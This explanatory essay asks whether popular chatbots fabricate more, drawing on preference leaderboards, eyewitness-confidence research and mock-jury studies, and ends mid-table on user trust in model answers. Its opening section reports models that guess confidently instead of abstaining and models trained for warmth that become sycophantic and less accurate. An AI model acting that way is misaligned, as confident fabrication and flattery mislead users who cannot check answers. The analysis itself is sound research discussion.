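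Some of the evidence supports this. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Sol scored 59 on a general capability index, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Terra scored 55. Yet HUMAINE participants preferred Terra to Sol, and Fable 5 to both. OpenAI's earlier models show a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 Chat, which OpenAI tuned for conversation, ranked 11th, while the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 ranked 40th and 42nd.

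But style can't be the whole explanation, since users pick a winner in about six in ten votes on task performance. In 199 direct comparisons between Terra and Sol, Terra won 74% of the decided votes on task performance and 61% on communication style. Bhatia infers that the two models sound alike and differ in substance, though the halo effect in HUMAINE's ratings makes this a little uncertain. Still, if style alone decided the votes, we would expect the gap to be larger on style.

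### Whether calibration cost GPT-5.6 votes

Bhatia's claim that calibration had no downside depends first on whether the models were well calibrated. Measuring calibration requires knowing which statements are true. An AI judge that reads a conversation without checking the facts can assess only whether the wording sounds suitably cautious. Bhatia describes the results as "machine-judged reads of conversation behavior" and treats them as support for the votes.

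Artificial Analysis found that Sol was slightly more accurate than its predecessor GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, a test with known answers, but had a higher hallucination rate, so it was more likely to guess instead of abstaining. The test used specialist questions and Sol's highest reasoning setting, so Sol may have behaved better in HUMAINE's everyday conversations. The result also isn't evidence about Terra. Still, it makes it doubtful that Sol was an honest model that voters underrated.

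Even if the judge was right, calibration and brevity are hard to separate. Suppose someone asks two models about a minor composer. One gives the three facts it has high confidence in, and the other adds a fabricated teacher and two fabricated operas. A participant who chooses the second answer will probably say it was more detailed, and Prolific would attribute the first model's loss to brevity, even though its answer was shorter only because it didn't fabricate anything.

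Flattery and warmth overlap in the same way. Few people would write that they preferred a model because it praised them, but they might well say that it seemed warmer. The reasons participants give therefore can't show that a model lost no popularity by not flattering them.

The comparison between Terra and Sol supports part of Bhatia's reading. Both models' answers contain little flattery, so flattery is unlikely to explain why Terra beats Sol 61% of the time. Terra's fuller answers are a better explanation. But because all three models flatter so little, comparing them with each other can't show how much flattery would have helped them against other models. Terra loses to GPT-5.2 Chat 57% of the time, and the votes don't show how much of that is due to warmth, flattery or something else.

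Prolific has also tried to predict people's choices from the conversations, using length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and AI-judged quality. The predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Prolific suspects that something it can't measure in the conversation decides the remaining third. Some of the wrong predictions could also arise because the same person might choose differently on another day. Either way, it would be premature to rule out, from one family of models, that calibration makes models less popular.

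A preference for warmth could also increase fabrication indirectly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models trained to be warm became less reliable, while models trained to be cold performed as well as before or better. A developer who makes a model warmer to win votes might then make it less truthful, even if no voter preferred a false answer. The preference for longer answers is less worrying, because Phare's results suggest that models are better at rejecting false premises when they have room to explain themselves.

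### The relation across models

Part of the difficulty is that a model can avoid false answers in two ways. If *a* is its accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate, the share of all questions it answers falsely is

(1 − *a*) × *h*.

A model can fabricate less by knowing more, which raises *a*, or by abstaining more, which lowers *h*. Voters may like the extra knowledge but dislike the abstentions.

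Imagine four models. Two strong ones answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and two weak ones answer 20. In each pair, one model guesses on 90% of the questions it can't answer and the other on 50%, and all the guesses are wrong. Suppose voters prefer strong models to weak ones and, between equally strong models, prefer the one that guesses more:

| Popularity rank | Model | False answers per 100 |
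|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong, guesses often | 36 |
| 2 | Strong, abstains often | 20 |
| 3 | Weak, guesses often | 72 |
| 4 | Weak, abstains often | 40 |

When two models know equally much, these voters always choose the one that fabricates more. The two popular models still give fewer false answers on average than the two unpopular ones, 28 compared with 56, and the rank correlation between popularity and giving few false answers is 0.6. A strong positive correlation like the one Berenstein describes could occur even if voters had this preference.

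The evidence doesn't show that popular models generally fabricate more. Popularity probably has a weak positive relation to factual accuracy, as Phare's second round suggests, along with Gemini 3 Pro, which led in both preference and factual knowledge. Popularity seems to have no relation, or a slightly negative one, to resisting false premises. It is unclear whether popular models admit ignorance more or less often, because Phare doesn't score this separately and HUMAINE doesn't check facts.

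Comparing leaderboards would help only a little. HUMAINE had ranked 54 models by July 2026, and Artificial Analysis had tested 86 on the new version of AA-Omniscience by October. Even if all 54 were on both lists, a correlation of −0.2 would not be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 190 models for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more in practice, because models from the same developer resemble each other. AA-Omniscience is precise enough, since scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991. HUMAINE's votes are much noisier, especially on trust, where most comparisons end in a tie.

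Individual conversations would be more informative. Prolific could fact-check a sample of transcripts and pick out the comparisons in which only one of the two models fabricated something. With 2,000 such decided votes, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Prolific would also need to know how the same models did against each other when neither fabricated, because the more truthful model may be better in other ways. For example, model A might beat model B 55% of the time when neither fabricates. If A still wins 55% when it alone fabricates, the voters probably didn't notice. If its share falls to 45%, they noticed and penalized it, and if it rises to 65%, the fabrications helped A win.

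## When eyewitness confidence tracks accuracy

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson told a North Carolina jury that Ronald Cotton had raped her. She had no doubt, and the jury convicted Cotton largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him and identified Bobby Poole as the rapist. The jurors had much the same problem as people who rate chatbots. They could see how sure Thompson was, but they couldn't check her memory against the facts.

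Thompson hadn't been so sure at first. In their research review, *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) write that she hesitated over the police photographs for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." She told PBS that after she chose Cotton's photograph, the police said, "We thought this might be the one." She chose Cotton again at a live lineup, saying, "This looks the most like him" (Gronlund and Benjamin, 2018).

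Cotton won a second trial, and his lawyer had Poole brought to court. According to the Toronto Star, Thompson looked at both men and told the jury it was Cotton. In 2000, after DNA evidence had proved her wrong, she no longer remembered hesitating over the photograph and wrote in the New York Times that she had been "completely confident" when she picked it out.

Wixted and Wells blame the legal system for this conviction, not Thompson. In their view, her hesitation over the photographs was a reliable warning, but the court relied on the certainty she acquired later. Her first words are less clear-cut than their account suggests. Gronlund and Benjamin report that she said "Yeah. This is the one" before she added "I think this is the guy." An officer who wrote down only the first remark would have recorded a confident identification.

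### Why the correlation looked weak

In the 1970s psychologists began to stage or film mock crimes, show the witnesses a lineup, and calculate the correlation between their confidence and accuracy. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Most early results were between 0 and 0.2. In 1995 Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler combined 30 experiments and found a higher correlation, 0.41, for witnesses who picked someone from the lineup.

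Many courts concluded that an eyewitness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Georgia's Supreme Court advised judges in 2005 to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, and Connecticut's wrote in 2012 that confidence and accuracy have "at best a weak correlation". DNA tests added to the distrust. By 2016 they had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the US, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them.

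But a low correlation doesn't mean that confident witnesses are often wrong. Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed in 1996 that the correlation can be low even when witnesses' confidence is perfectly calibrated. Imagine two towns in which 200 witnesses each pick someone from a lineup:

| Stated confidence | Town A: right | Town A: wrong | Town B: right | Town B: wrong | Share right in both towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
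| 95% | 19 | 1 | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| 70% | 112 | 48 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| 45% | 9 | 11 | 36 | 44 | 45% |

In both towns 140 of the 200 witnesses are right, and calibration is perfect. Yet the correlation is 0.24 in town A and 0.49 in town B. With perfect calibration, the correlation is

*r* = *σ* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the witnesses' stated confidence and *p* is the overall share who are right. Here *p* is 0.7 in both towns, but *σ* is about 0.11 in town A and 0.22 in town B. The correlation is lower in town A only because most of its witnesses are moderately confident. A juror who hears from a witness with 95% confidence has equally good reason to believe that witness in either town.

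### Accuracy at each level of confidence

Wixted and Wells therefore asked instead how often a suspect is guilty when a witness picks that suspect with a given level of confidence. A lineup usually consists of one suspect and at least five "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If a witness picks a filler, the police know the witness is wrong and nobody prosecutes the filler, so a court only needs to know about witnesses who picked the suspect.

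In a typical experiment, half the lineups include the culprit and half have another innocent person in the culprit's place. For each level of confidence, accuracy is

*G* / (*G* + *I*),

where *G* is the number of times witnesses picked a guilty suspect and *I* the number of times they picked an innocent one. Most experimenters hadn't named anyone as the innocent suspect. In those cases, Wixted and Wells took all the picks from lineups without the culprit and divided them by the number of people in the lineup.

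Suppose 100 highly confident witnesses each pick someone from a six-person lineup. Of these, 85 correctly pick the culprit and 15 pick someone from a lineup that doesn't include the culprit, so 85% of the picks are correct. But if nobody in those 15 lineups stands out, only a sixth of the mistaken picks, or 2.5 on average, will be of the suspect. Then 85 of the 87.5 suspect identifications, or 97%, are correct.

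Wixted and Wells found almost exactly this figure when they averaged 15 experiments that used a 100-point confidence scale. Witnesses who were 90% to 100% confident were right about the suspect 97.1% of the time, and individual experiments ranged only from 94.2% to 99.7%. Witnesses who were 0% to 20% confident were right 63.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The fillers account for part of this high accuracy, because most witnesses who make a mistake pick a filler instead of the suspect. Testimony about the colour of a car or the words of a threat has no such safeguard. Wixted and Wells included only experiments on recognising faces, so the 97% figure doesn't apply to testimony in general.

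Signal detection theory, a model of how people decide on uncertain evidence, can explain why confidence tracks accuracy. The witness compares each face with memory and feels a stronger or weaker match. High confidence requires a strong match, which the culprit's face produces much more often than a stranger's. In one illustration, witnesses identify 37% of guilty suspects and 2% of innocent ones with high confidence. If guilty and innocent suspects are equally common, about 95% of these identifications are right. Witnesses identify another 13% of guilty suspects and 9% of innocent ones with low confidence, so only about 59% of those identifications are right.

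On this account, a poor memory should make witnesses less confident without making the confident ones less reliable. Several experiments support this. In one, a week's delay reduced overall accuracy, but witnesses who were still highly confident were right as often as those who saw the lineup immediately. But in an experiment on viewing distance, the accuracy of highly confident witnesses fell to about 70% at the longest distances, though the experimenters showed them single faces rather than lineups.

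### The pristine conditions

The 97% comes from experiments that met, or were designed to meet, five conditions that Wixted and Wells call "pristine":

- The lineup contains only one suspect.
- The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers.
- The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may not be in the lineup.
- The officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is.
- The officer records the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

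Thompson told PBS she was warned that the culprit might not be among the photographs. But every photograph showed a suspect, so the police could have charged whomever she chose. The officers' remark about her choice also shows that they knew whom they suspected.

The second condition strongly affects accuracy. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) showed people a film of a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, highly confident identifications were right about 66% of the time. When everyone had it, or the experimenters covered it on every face, the figure was about 86%. Wixted and Wells can't explain why even these fair lineups fell short of the usual 95% or so.

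### Lineups in Houston

Accuracy is harder to measure in real cases than in mock crimes, because the police can't be sure that a witness picked the culprit. Wixted and other researchers estimated it indirectly from 348 six-person lineups that the Houston police held in robbery cases in 2013. The witnesses didn't know the suspects, and the officers didn't know which person was the suspect.

Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each suspect appeared with five fillers, so if innocent suspects attracted no more picks than any one filler, witnesses picked about three innocent suspects (17 divided by 5). The other 69 of the 72, or 96%, would then be guilty. A more formal model put the figure at about 97% for high confidence and 50% for low confidence.

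The estimate depends on the lineups being fair. The researchers tested 30 of them by showing them to people who knew only the witnesses' descriptions. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the one in six expected by chance. But lineups from another part of the study failed the same test. If witnesses picked innocent suspects twice as often as each filler, the estimate would fall from 96% to about 91%.

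Accuracy also depends on how often the police put the right person in the lineup. In the experiments, they usually did so half the time, and the 97.1% corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 that the chosen suspect is guilty. If only one lineup in ten contained the culprit, the odds would fall to 3.7 to 1, and highly confident witnesses would be right 79% of the time. The Houston model estimated that 35% of the lineups contained the culprit, so highly confident witnesses would still be right about 95% of the time. Other police forces may include the culprit less often. In a study of 306 Northern California lineups in which the witness picked someone, the police had no earlier evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases.

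Guilty pleas can further reduce the accuracy of the confident identifications that reach trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 highly confident identifications, of which 2% are wrong. If all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, only 294 guilty suspects go to trial. Innocent people then make up 40% of the defendants at trial, compared with 2% of the suspects identified. Under other assumptions about pleas and prosecutions, 96% of the identifications at trial are still right, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

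### How feedback inflates confidence

A witness's confidence is useful only if it comes from their memory, and other people can easily raise it. After Thompson identified Cotton, the officer running the lineup told her she had done a "good job", according to the Innocence Project's *Crime victim calls for better identification practices in Georgia* (2007).

Wells and Bradfield tested the effect of such remarks in 1998. Participants watched a crime involving a gunman and then chose someone from a lineup that didn't include him, so every identification was wrong. The experimenters told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect," and gave others no feedback. They then asked all the participants how certain they had been when they made the identification.

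The feedback changed people's memory of how certain they had been. *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one experiment of this kind. About 11% of those who received no feedback said they had been positive or nearly positive, compared with 45% of those who were told they were right. In Wells and Bradfield's study, most participants denied that the feedback had influenced them, but it had influenced them just as much as it influenced those who admitted it.

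Steblay, Wells and Douglass later combined experiments with 7,000 participants in *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014). The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* gives the effect sizes in standard deviations. Praise raised remembered certainty by 0.98, which puts the average witness who heard it above about 84% of those who didn't, and it raised willingness to testify by the same amount. It also improved witnesses' accounts of how good their view had been (0.58) and how closely they had paid attention (0.48), although the remark couldn't have changed either.

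Feedback has less effect on witnesses who are right than on those who are wrong, so it narrows the difference in confidence between them. Even if it affected both equally, it would make high confidence less informative. In town A, 19 of the 20 witnesses with 95% confidence were right. Suppose praise raises the confidence of a quarter of the 70% group to 95%, regardless of whether they are right. The 95% group now has 47 witnesses who are right and 13 who are wrong, so its accuracy has dropped from 95% to 78%, although nobody's memory has changed.

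An officer can raise a witness's confidence without saying anything so explicit. In 2001 Garrioch and Brimacombe had volunteers run lineups from a fixed script, and led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a certain position. Witnesses who chose the person in that position were much more confident than witnesses whose volunteers hadn't been led to believe this. All the volunteers thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. This unnoticed influence is the main argument for having lineups run by an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is.

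Delaying the feedback doesn't protect the witness either. The US National Science Foundation reports that the remark still distorted memories when it came 48 hours after the identification. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* also describes the effect outside the laboratory, in 134 witnesses to real crimes in the UK. Before these witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler, the two groups gave reliably different answers to several questions. Real witnesses' first reports can therefore contain useful information, which the police may lose if they give feedback before recording them.

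### The dispute over real cases

Wixted and Wells write that in most DNA exonerations with a mistaken eyewitness, the witness had low confidence at the start. If so, the courts could have avoided many of these convictions by paying attention to the witness's confidence at the first identification. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence*, reply that nobody knows how confident most of these witnesses were at the start. Garrett, a law professor, had collected the cases that Wixted and Wells cite.

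Garrett obtained the trial records for 161 exonerated people whom eyewitnesses had misidentified. At least one early warning about the identification appeared in 91 of the trials (57%). In only 34 (21%) did witnesses testify that they had been uncertain at first. In 64 (40%), witnesses had originally picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 (9%) they said they had never seen the culprit's face.

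Even that testimony came from memory, often long after the lineup. Recordings of the whole identification procedure exist for only four of the 161 cases. Thompson's newspaper article shows how a witness can forget an early doubt, so more of these witnesses may have hesitated than the trials reveal. But some may have been certain from the start. Even complete records couldn't show how often confident witnesses are wrong, because the exonerations include only mistakes. Researchers would also need to know how many confident witnesses were right.

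Berkowitz and colleagues also note that high confidence is a less reliable sign of accuracy in some witnesses. They cite a 2019 study by Grabman, Dobolyi and others in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. In people with excellent face recognition, confidence and accuracy were strongly related. Confidence, decision speed and face recognition ability together predicted accuracy better than confidence alone. Confidence is also a weaker guide in people aged 40 or over, and children under 11 tend to be overconfident when they are wrong.

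The 60% is comparable with Wixted and Wells's 97% only if filler picks were counted the same way in both. In the six-person example above, counting filler picks as errors reduced 97% to 85%. If the two figures are comparable, both can be true as long as poor face recognisers are a small part of the confident group. For that group to average 97%, at most about 7% of its members could have an accuracy of 60%, even if everyone else were always right. A juror still has to judge one particular witness, usually without knowing how good that person is at recognising faces.

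Another objection is that the witness's memory may already have been tested before the first official lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who sees a newspaper photograph of an arrested man, decides that he is the attacker, and later picks him from a lineup with high confidence. The police could run that lineup perfectly and still record confidence that came partly from the newspaper. In 46% of 703 exonerations involving mistaken eyewitnesses, the police had first suspected the innocent person because of something an eyewitness remembered, such as a description or a chance sighting in the street.

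Berkowitz and colleagues accuse some researchers of believing that "confidence trumps all", though those researchers deny it. Their evidence weakens the claim that confident first identifications are rarely wrong in real cases. It is less relevant to the laboratory finding, because Wixted and Wells limit their claim to adults and to lineups that meet the pristine conditions.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, worry that courts will make the opposite mistake and ignore confidence whenever a lineup breaks one of the rules. They point out that confidence being informative under pristine conditions doesn't mean it is informative only under those conditions. In Wixted and Wells's data on unfair lineups, confident witnesses were right less often than in fair lineups, but still more often than hesitant witnesses.

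Some conditions also matter more than others. In an experiment by Mickes and colleagues, 93% of suspect identifications were right whether or not the witnesses had heard that the culprit might be absent, so a juror who considered only whether the police gave that warning would learn little about the witness's accuracy. Mickes and colleagues add that expert advice on the best procedure changes. Only six years earlier, researchers might have required the police to show the faces one at a time, but newer evidence suggests that this may make identifications less accurate.

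### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that a witness's confidence in court is a poor guide to accuracy. Wixted and Wells think jurors should ignore it, while Berkowitz and colleagues think judges should warn jurors about it because jurors rely heavily on confidence. Both sides also treat early hesitation as a warning sign and agree that confidence at the first identification can be informative in some conditions. Elizabeth Loftus, one of Berkowitz's co-authors, had already credited Wixted and Wells with "important new findings" in a commentary with Rachel Greenspan, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. The two sides still disagree about how far to trust a confident first identification from ordinary police work.

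They also agree that the police should record the identification, preferably on video, before anyone can influence the witness. Wixted and Wells want records of failed identifications as well, because picking a filler or nobody is some evidence that the suspect is innocent. In a survey of US police agencies published in 2013, 37% said they didn't write a report when the witness failed to pick the suspect.

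The police in the Cotton case believed that the same man had raped a second woman that night, but she couldn't identify anyone when they showed her the lineup, according to the Innocence Project's *Ronald Cotton*. The Toronto Star reports that she pointed to Cotton at the second trial.

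## How mock jurors judge confident witnesses

Eyewitness confidence can be a good or a poor guide to accuracy, depending on how the police collect it, but jurors have to interpret it either way. In mock-jury experiments, researchers vary how sure a witness sounds, keep the other evidence the same, and compare the verdicts. Confidence generally makes a witness more believable, but it can count against the witness once listeners learn that something the witness was sure of is false.

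### A robbery trial in 64 versions

In *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (1989), Penrod and Cutler describe a mock-jury experiment they ran with Hedy Dexter. They showed 321 students and 129 experienced jurors a 45-minute video of a trial for the armed robbery of a liquor store. The case rested on the store clerk, who had picked the defendant from a lineup. In half the videos she said she was 100% confident that she had picked the right man, and in the other half she said she was 80% confident.

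The researchers varied nine other facts. For example, the robber wore either a knit cap that hid his hair or no hat, and the clerk saw the lineup either two days or two weeks after the crime. The police either filled the lineup with people who matched her description of the robber or used anyone available. Earlier research had linked these facts to how often witnesses are right, and the lawyers in the video stressed them in their closing arguments.

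When the clerk was 100% confident, 51% of the jurors convicted, compared with 37% when she was 80% confident. None of the other nine facts significantly affected the verdicts of the whole group, although the jurors usually remembered the viewing conditions correctly. With about 225 jurors for each version of a fact, the experiment could have missed differences of less than about nine percentage points. But the clerk sounded fairly sure even at 80%, so a modest change in her confidence mattered more than a disguise or an unfair lineup.

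Perhaps the jurors thought the clerk had already allowed for the poor conditions when she judged her own confidence. To test this, the researchers asked them how likely an average person would be to identify the robber correctly in the same circumstances. The clerk's confidence didn't affect their answers, but the cap, the delay and the fillers still had no effect either.

Slane and Dodson (2022), in *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt*, combined 35 studies and found that confidence had what they call modest effects, of 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations. (The difference between 51% and 37% is about 0.3 on that scale.) They also found that confidence expressed at trial persuades mock jurors as much as confidence expressed at the lineup, although other people may have inflated the witness's confidence by the time of the trial.

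### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone, who named it in 2004, argued that people assume more confident advice is better even when the adviser's record suggests otherwise.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney think listeners are more discerning than that. They argue that people who know nothing else about a speaker presume the speaker is well calibrated, meaning confident when right and hesitant when wrong, but drop that presumption when they get evidence against it. The two accounts make the same prediction until the listener finds out whether the speaker was right.

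### When an error comes to light

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how confidence and errors affect a witness's credibility. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students in the first experiment each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. A key witness was either certain of his testimony or admitted that he wasn't. In half the versions he also made a mistake, saying that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

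The students found the confident witness more credible than the hesitant one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. The hesitant witness who made the mistake led to about as many guilty verdicts as the confident witness who didn't, though this comparison is rough because only about 12 students saw each version.

In the second experiment of *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* (Lebensfeld, 2022), 103 people read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. The first witness was highly confident about everything. The second was just as confident about the accident and the weather, but less sure about what he had been doing earlier that day. Participants rated the first witness higher. They then learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather but wrong about their own activities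 earlier that day, and rated them again.

The confident witness lost more credibility than the less confident one. Jarrett writes that the less confident witness was now more credible, while Lebensfeld describes the two as similarly credible, so it is safer to say only that the confident witness was no longer the more credible of the two.

The mistake had nothing to do with who caused the accident, but it still affected how credible the witness seemed overall. Jarrett quotes the researchers' warning that "the thirteenth stroke of the clock will cast the other twelve in doubt". Doubting a witness's other statements after one mistake can be reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks a witness is equally likely to be careful, with 95% of his confident statements true, or a bluffer, with 60% true. If one confident statement then proves true and another false, the chance that he is a bluffer rises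 from 50% to 83%.

Lebensfeld describes a similar result with lineups. People trusted a witness's later identification less if the witness had first picked a filler with high confidence rather than hesitantly.

### Calibration and good reasons

The car accident experiment did not show whether people believed the second witness more because he was well calibrated or just because he was less confident. In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun and colleagues added versions in which the less confident witness was poorly calibrated, because he was wrong about the detail he was sure of and right about the one he was unsure of. They concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains whom people believe, and that credibility depends on showing good calibration.

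In another experiment in the follow-up, the witness confidently misidentified a passenger in one of the cars, but he had an excuse because the passenger had an identical twin. Lebensfeld reports that the witness's credibility returned to its earlier level once participants learned about the twin. They seem to have considered whether he had good reason to be confident, and not only whether he was right.

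*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports an online replication with 108 participants and a new experiment with 109 in which both witnesses had identified the right passenger. Participants in the new experiment eventually learned from security camera footage that the passenger's back had been turned the whole time, so the witnesses could not have seen his face. The table shows how many participants believed the confident witness over the hesitant one at each stage.

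| What participants had learned | Both witnesses wrong | Both witnesses right |
|---|---|---|
| The testimony only | 63% | 65% |
| Whether the identification was correct | 22% | 74% |
| The twin, or the turned back | 63% | 49% |

The confident witness lost support for a true statement when it turned out to be a lucky guess. The hesitant witness's credibility ratings hardly changed in either experiment. Speakers who sound confident risk losing credibility, but only if the listener finds out what happened.

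Using calibration also seems harder than using confidence or accuracy on its own. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that five- and six-year-olds considered both confidence and accuracy when judging a speaker, but only adults rated speakers lower for poor calibration.

### Confident liars

In the experiments on exposed errors, the researchers told participants about the errors or put a contradiction in the transcript. Tetterton and Warren (2005), in *Using Witness Confidence Can Impair the Ability to Detect Deception*, gave their participants no such help. They showed 41 students videos of four people, two telling true stories and two telling false ones. In each pair, one speaker appeared confident and the other didn't. Three months later they repeated the test with 217 students, telling some to use the speakers' confidence and others to ignore it.

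The students did no better than chance at telling truth from lies. They rated confident speakers as more truthful, but very few said they had used confidence to decide, even among those told to use it. They also tended to find the false stories more believable than the true ones. This may be due more to differences between the four speakers than to lying, because men told both false stories and women told both true ones. Still, the experiment shows that listeners may learn little from a speaker's manner when they cannot check the story another way.

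### Poor viewing conditions and warnings

Listeners sometimes discount a witness's confidence even when they haven't learned of any error. Lebensfeld describes experiments, run with Laura Smalarz, in which people read short crime stories. Some stories mentioned that the witness was drunk, that the culprit wore a disguise, or that the witness saw the culprit in poor light or from far away. These details lowered readers' belief in all the witnesses, but it fell most for the highly confident ones, and readers ended up believing highly and moderately confident witnesses about equally.

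This seems to contradict the robbery trial, in which the viewing conditions made no clear difference. The format may explain the discrepancy, because a poor view stands out in a short story, while jurors in the robbery trial heard about 20 such facts in 45 minutes. Penrod and Cutler had argued that experiments that vary only one or two facts can exaggerate how much those facts matter to jurors. A real trial is more like the videotaped robbery trial in the number of facts jurors hear.

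Lebensfeld suspected that readers saw the very confident witnesses as poorly calibrated, since nobody should be that sure after such a poor view. The thesis experiment didn't support this explanation, possibly because the information about calibration didn't change readers' impressions as intended. The readers may also have been too doubtful, because some researchers argue that a highly confident identification from a fair lineup is usually correct even after a poor view.

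Detail can also make a confident witness seem less confident. Lebensfeld cites experiments by Dodson and Dobolyi in which people judged a witness to be less confident when the witness explained an identification with a reason such as "I remember his eyes" than when the witness gave no reason, especially if the witness had expressed high confidence. A vague reason, such as "He is very familiar," did not have this effect. Their explanation is that people can look at the suspect's eyes and decide for themselves whether they are distinctive, but can't check a feeling of familiarity.

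General warnings have less effect. *Effects of jury warnings on perceptions of eyewitness credibility* (2025) reports that warning jurors about how confidence relates to accuracy didn't change their perceptions. Penrod and Cutler likewise found no benefit from judges' instructions, though in one of their studies an expert witness led jurors to rely less on confidence and more on the viewing conditions. Instructions in favor of confident witnesses also have little effect. When Lebensfeld and Smalarz used jury instructions to tell readers that confident witnesses are reliable even after a poor view, the readers still doubted such witnesses.

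When a warning or a description of a dark street does make jurors more skeptical, it lowers their trust in every confident witness it applies to, including those who are right. To tell reliable confident witnesses from unreliable ones, jurors need to learn that a particular confident statement was false or had no good basis.

### When checking has a price

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) directly tested how much depends on this information. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their guess. They earned lottery tickets for accuracy. The fictional adviser was either very confident (95% on average) or not (30%), and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs.

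In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong, as the calibration account predicts. Among advisers who were right, participants rated the confident ones more credible.

In the second study, 377 participants received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, no feedback, or the option to buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a photograph could earn them two at most. The researchers measured the adviser's influence as

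|final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|,

which is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if the participant adopts it completely. The averages were:

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, participants followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones, and the small difference between how much they followed confident and hesitant advisers could have been due to chance. Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers much more than hesitant ones, and accuracy had no effect. Participants who had to pay for feedback also followed confident advisers more.

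Those participants bought feedback about 32% of the time when the adviser was hesitant, but only 13% of the time when the adviser was confident. Whether the adviser was right made no difference. Confidence made the advice more persuasive, and it also made errors less likely to be discovered, even though confident errors would have damaged an adviser's credibility the most.

A short chat in which nobody checks anything resembles the condition without feedback. None of these experiments involved chatbots, so the comparison is an inference, but it suggests that users will trust a firmly stated fabrication just as they would a true answer, and will think a model less knowledgeable if its answer expresses uncertainty. Comparing two models helps only a little, because conflicting answers show the user that at least one is wrong but not which one. Participants who had read only the two witnesses'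 testimony were in a similar position, and almost two-thirds of them believed the confident witness. The user could look up the answer, but may see less need to if the answer sounds certain.

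## How closely chatbot users' trust follows accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model gave to each of its answers with how likely people thought that answer was to be right. The model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read its explanations told them apart only a little better than chance.

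The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are several generations old, so the figures are not reliable estimates for current models. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that readers still have much the same difficulty.

### Users' confidence and the model's own

In the first experiment, 122 people in the US each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's own probability. For exam questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

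To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (*n*<sub>m</sub> / *N*) × |conf<sub>m</sub> − acc<sub>m</sub>|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*<sub>m</sub> the number in bin *m*, conf<sub>m</sub> the average confidence in that bin and acc<sub>m</sub> the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a user rates 100 answers, and the ratings fall into three bins:

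| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.23. If the user becomes warier and lowers every rating by 23 points, the ECE falls to 0.07, but the user is no better at telling which answers are right.

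Steyvers and colleagues therefore also calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how often right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones (0.5 is chance). The AUC doesn't change if every rating drops by the same amount. The last column of the table gives the results of a second experiment, in which the researchers tested wording matched to the model's confidence.

| | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
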